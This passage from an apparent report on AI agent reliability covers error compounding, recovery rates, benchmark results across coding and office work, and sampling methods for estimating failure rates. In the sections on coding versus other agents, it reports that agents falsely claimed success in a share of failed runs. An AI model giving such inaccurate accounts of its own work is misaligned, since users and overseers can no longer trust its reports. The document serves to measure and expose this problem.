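Real errors probably cluster. An agent that misunderstands a customer in its first message is likely to choose the wrong order, calculate the wrong refund and send the wrong confirmation. Some tasks are also harder than others. If half of the tasks have a 2% chance of error per step and the other half 18%, the average is still 10%, but 56% of seven-step jobs succeed, compared with 48% if every task had a 10% chance of error per step.

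Recovery matters even more. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the chance of finishing *n* independent steps without a lasting error is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

The table keeps the 10% error rate and changes only the share of errors that the agent repairs.

| Errors repaired | Success over 7 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
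| None | 48% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 93% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Coding agents sometimes make hundreds of tool calls and still complete the task. If errors are independent, an agent that finishes half of its 100-call tasks leaves an error unrepaired in only about 0.7% of calls, so it either makes few errors or repairs most of them. A company that wants to use the formula should estimate this rate from its own runs instead of assuming 10%.

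Agents need feedback to recover from mistakes, so the calculation depends most on steps where a wrong action produces no error, such as the purchases that Odoo accepted even though they broke company policy.

Results from the Remote Labor Index also count against treating length as the main cause of failure. Agents did not succeed less often on jobs that took human professionals longer, and may have succeeded slightly more often. Hours of human work are not the same as steps by an agent, so this doesn't disprove the formula. But agents failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. The Center for AI Safety notes that human working time does predict difficulty in coding, so a rule that developers learn from coding agents may mislead them on other kinds of work.

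### No measured rate from everyday use

None of these sources gives a failure rate for agents in live customer service, office work, finance or health care. Published results from live use tend to be about benefits. For example, Chaney reports that hospital systems in Japan saved more than 400 staff hours and made about $1.5 million in extra revenue with Fujitsu's support. These figures don't show how many cases the agents handled or got wrong.

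Companies usually keep such records private, and many may not have them. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers. Those 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. A team also may not learn, for example, that an agent mishandled an insurance case until the insurer loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

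Even with good records, a company would have to decide whether to count errors before or after human review. Suppose an agent gets 20% of refunds wrong and a person who approves each refund catches 90% of the errors. Only 2% of customers then receive a wrong refund, and the company could truthfully publish either figure. Someone who read only "2%" and removed the approval step would see ten times as many wrong refunds as expected.

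### Coding agents and other agents

Some evidence supports what many people suspect, that agents fail more often outside coding. In Epoch's tests, the leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgment. The same models often finish large programming tasks, but most of their freelance projects fall short of a professional's standard.

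But the ranking doesn't hold for every model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law, biology, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result, yet the researchers describe it as bad at software engineering.

Task difficulty can easily affect failure rates more than the type of work does. Agents failed about 18% of the customer-service runs in tau2-bench, while the three models that estimated their own chances of success failed 65% to 78% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro. This gap is not evidence that customer service is the safer use, because the models differed and a typical programming task in SWE-bench Pro was much longer. Comparing the Remote Labor Index with an easy coding benchmark would be just as unfair, but would make coding look safer.

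There is even less evidence that other agents fail with less warning than coding agents do. In tau2-bench, the share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 3% for telecom to 47% for retail. Rates vary so much within customer service that a single figure for "non-coding agents" would mean little. The session logs and the tests by model developers show that coding agents give false reports too. The feedback an agent gets probably matters more than the subject it works on, since business software and test suites can both let a mistake pass without an error.

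A fair comparison would run the same model in the same harness on coding and office tasks that take people about the same time. Researchers would define failure the same way for both, check the final state of each system, and record what the agent claimed. If the agent falsely claimed success in 10% of runs for one kind of work and 15% for the other, researchers would need about 680 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

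### Why coding failures are easier to find

Coding leaves unusually good records. A developer can rerun a project's tests after the agent finishes. The version history shows which lines changed and when, so a team can often trace a fault to one change and undo it. Many projects are public, and some developers publish their whole conversations with agents. Pan and colleagues call coding "a rare case" because compilers and tests can check the work quickly, while most other agents operate without fast automatic signals.

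Office work also leaves traces, but they are harder to use. A customer database may show that an agent granted an $80 refund but not that the customer was entitled to only $60. An email can't be recalled once someone has acted on it. Conversations with customers and patients contain private information, so companies have good reasons not to publish them, and researchers have to rely on invented companies and simulated customers.

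These differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose a coding agent and an office agent each fail 10 tasks in 100. Tests and reviewers find eight of the coding failures, while customers and managers find three of the office failures. A survey of known failures would put the rates at 8% and 3%. The office agent would look safer because seven of its failures are undiscovered, compared with two of the coding agent's. There is so much evidence about coding agents partly because people can see their failures.

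### Measuring a rate without automatic tests

A company can still measure the failure rate of an agent that does not write code by having people check a random sample of its cases. At least two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, including the one whose agent prepares insurance approvals, use an LLM to score each result. Experts review the results with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

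Suppose an agent handles 10,000 insurance cases in a month. The judge gives 1,000 of them low scores, and experts find 200 errors there. The experts also check 300 of the other 9,000 cases at random and find 6 errors, or 2%. At that rate, the 9,000 cases contain about 180 errors, so the estimated total is 380 errors, a failure rate of 3.8%. If the company had counted only the errors found in the low-scoring cases, it would have reported a failure rate of 2%.

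The estimate is rough because it is based on six errors. The 95% interval for the high-scoring cases runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, which puts the overall rate between 2.8% and 5.9%. Checking more of the high-scoring cases would narrow that range. The experts should see the patient's file and the insurer's rules as well as the agent's summary. If they also record whether the agent expressed doubt in each case, the company can calculate how often the agent fails without warning, which none of the famous percentages measures.
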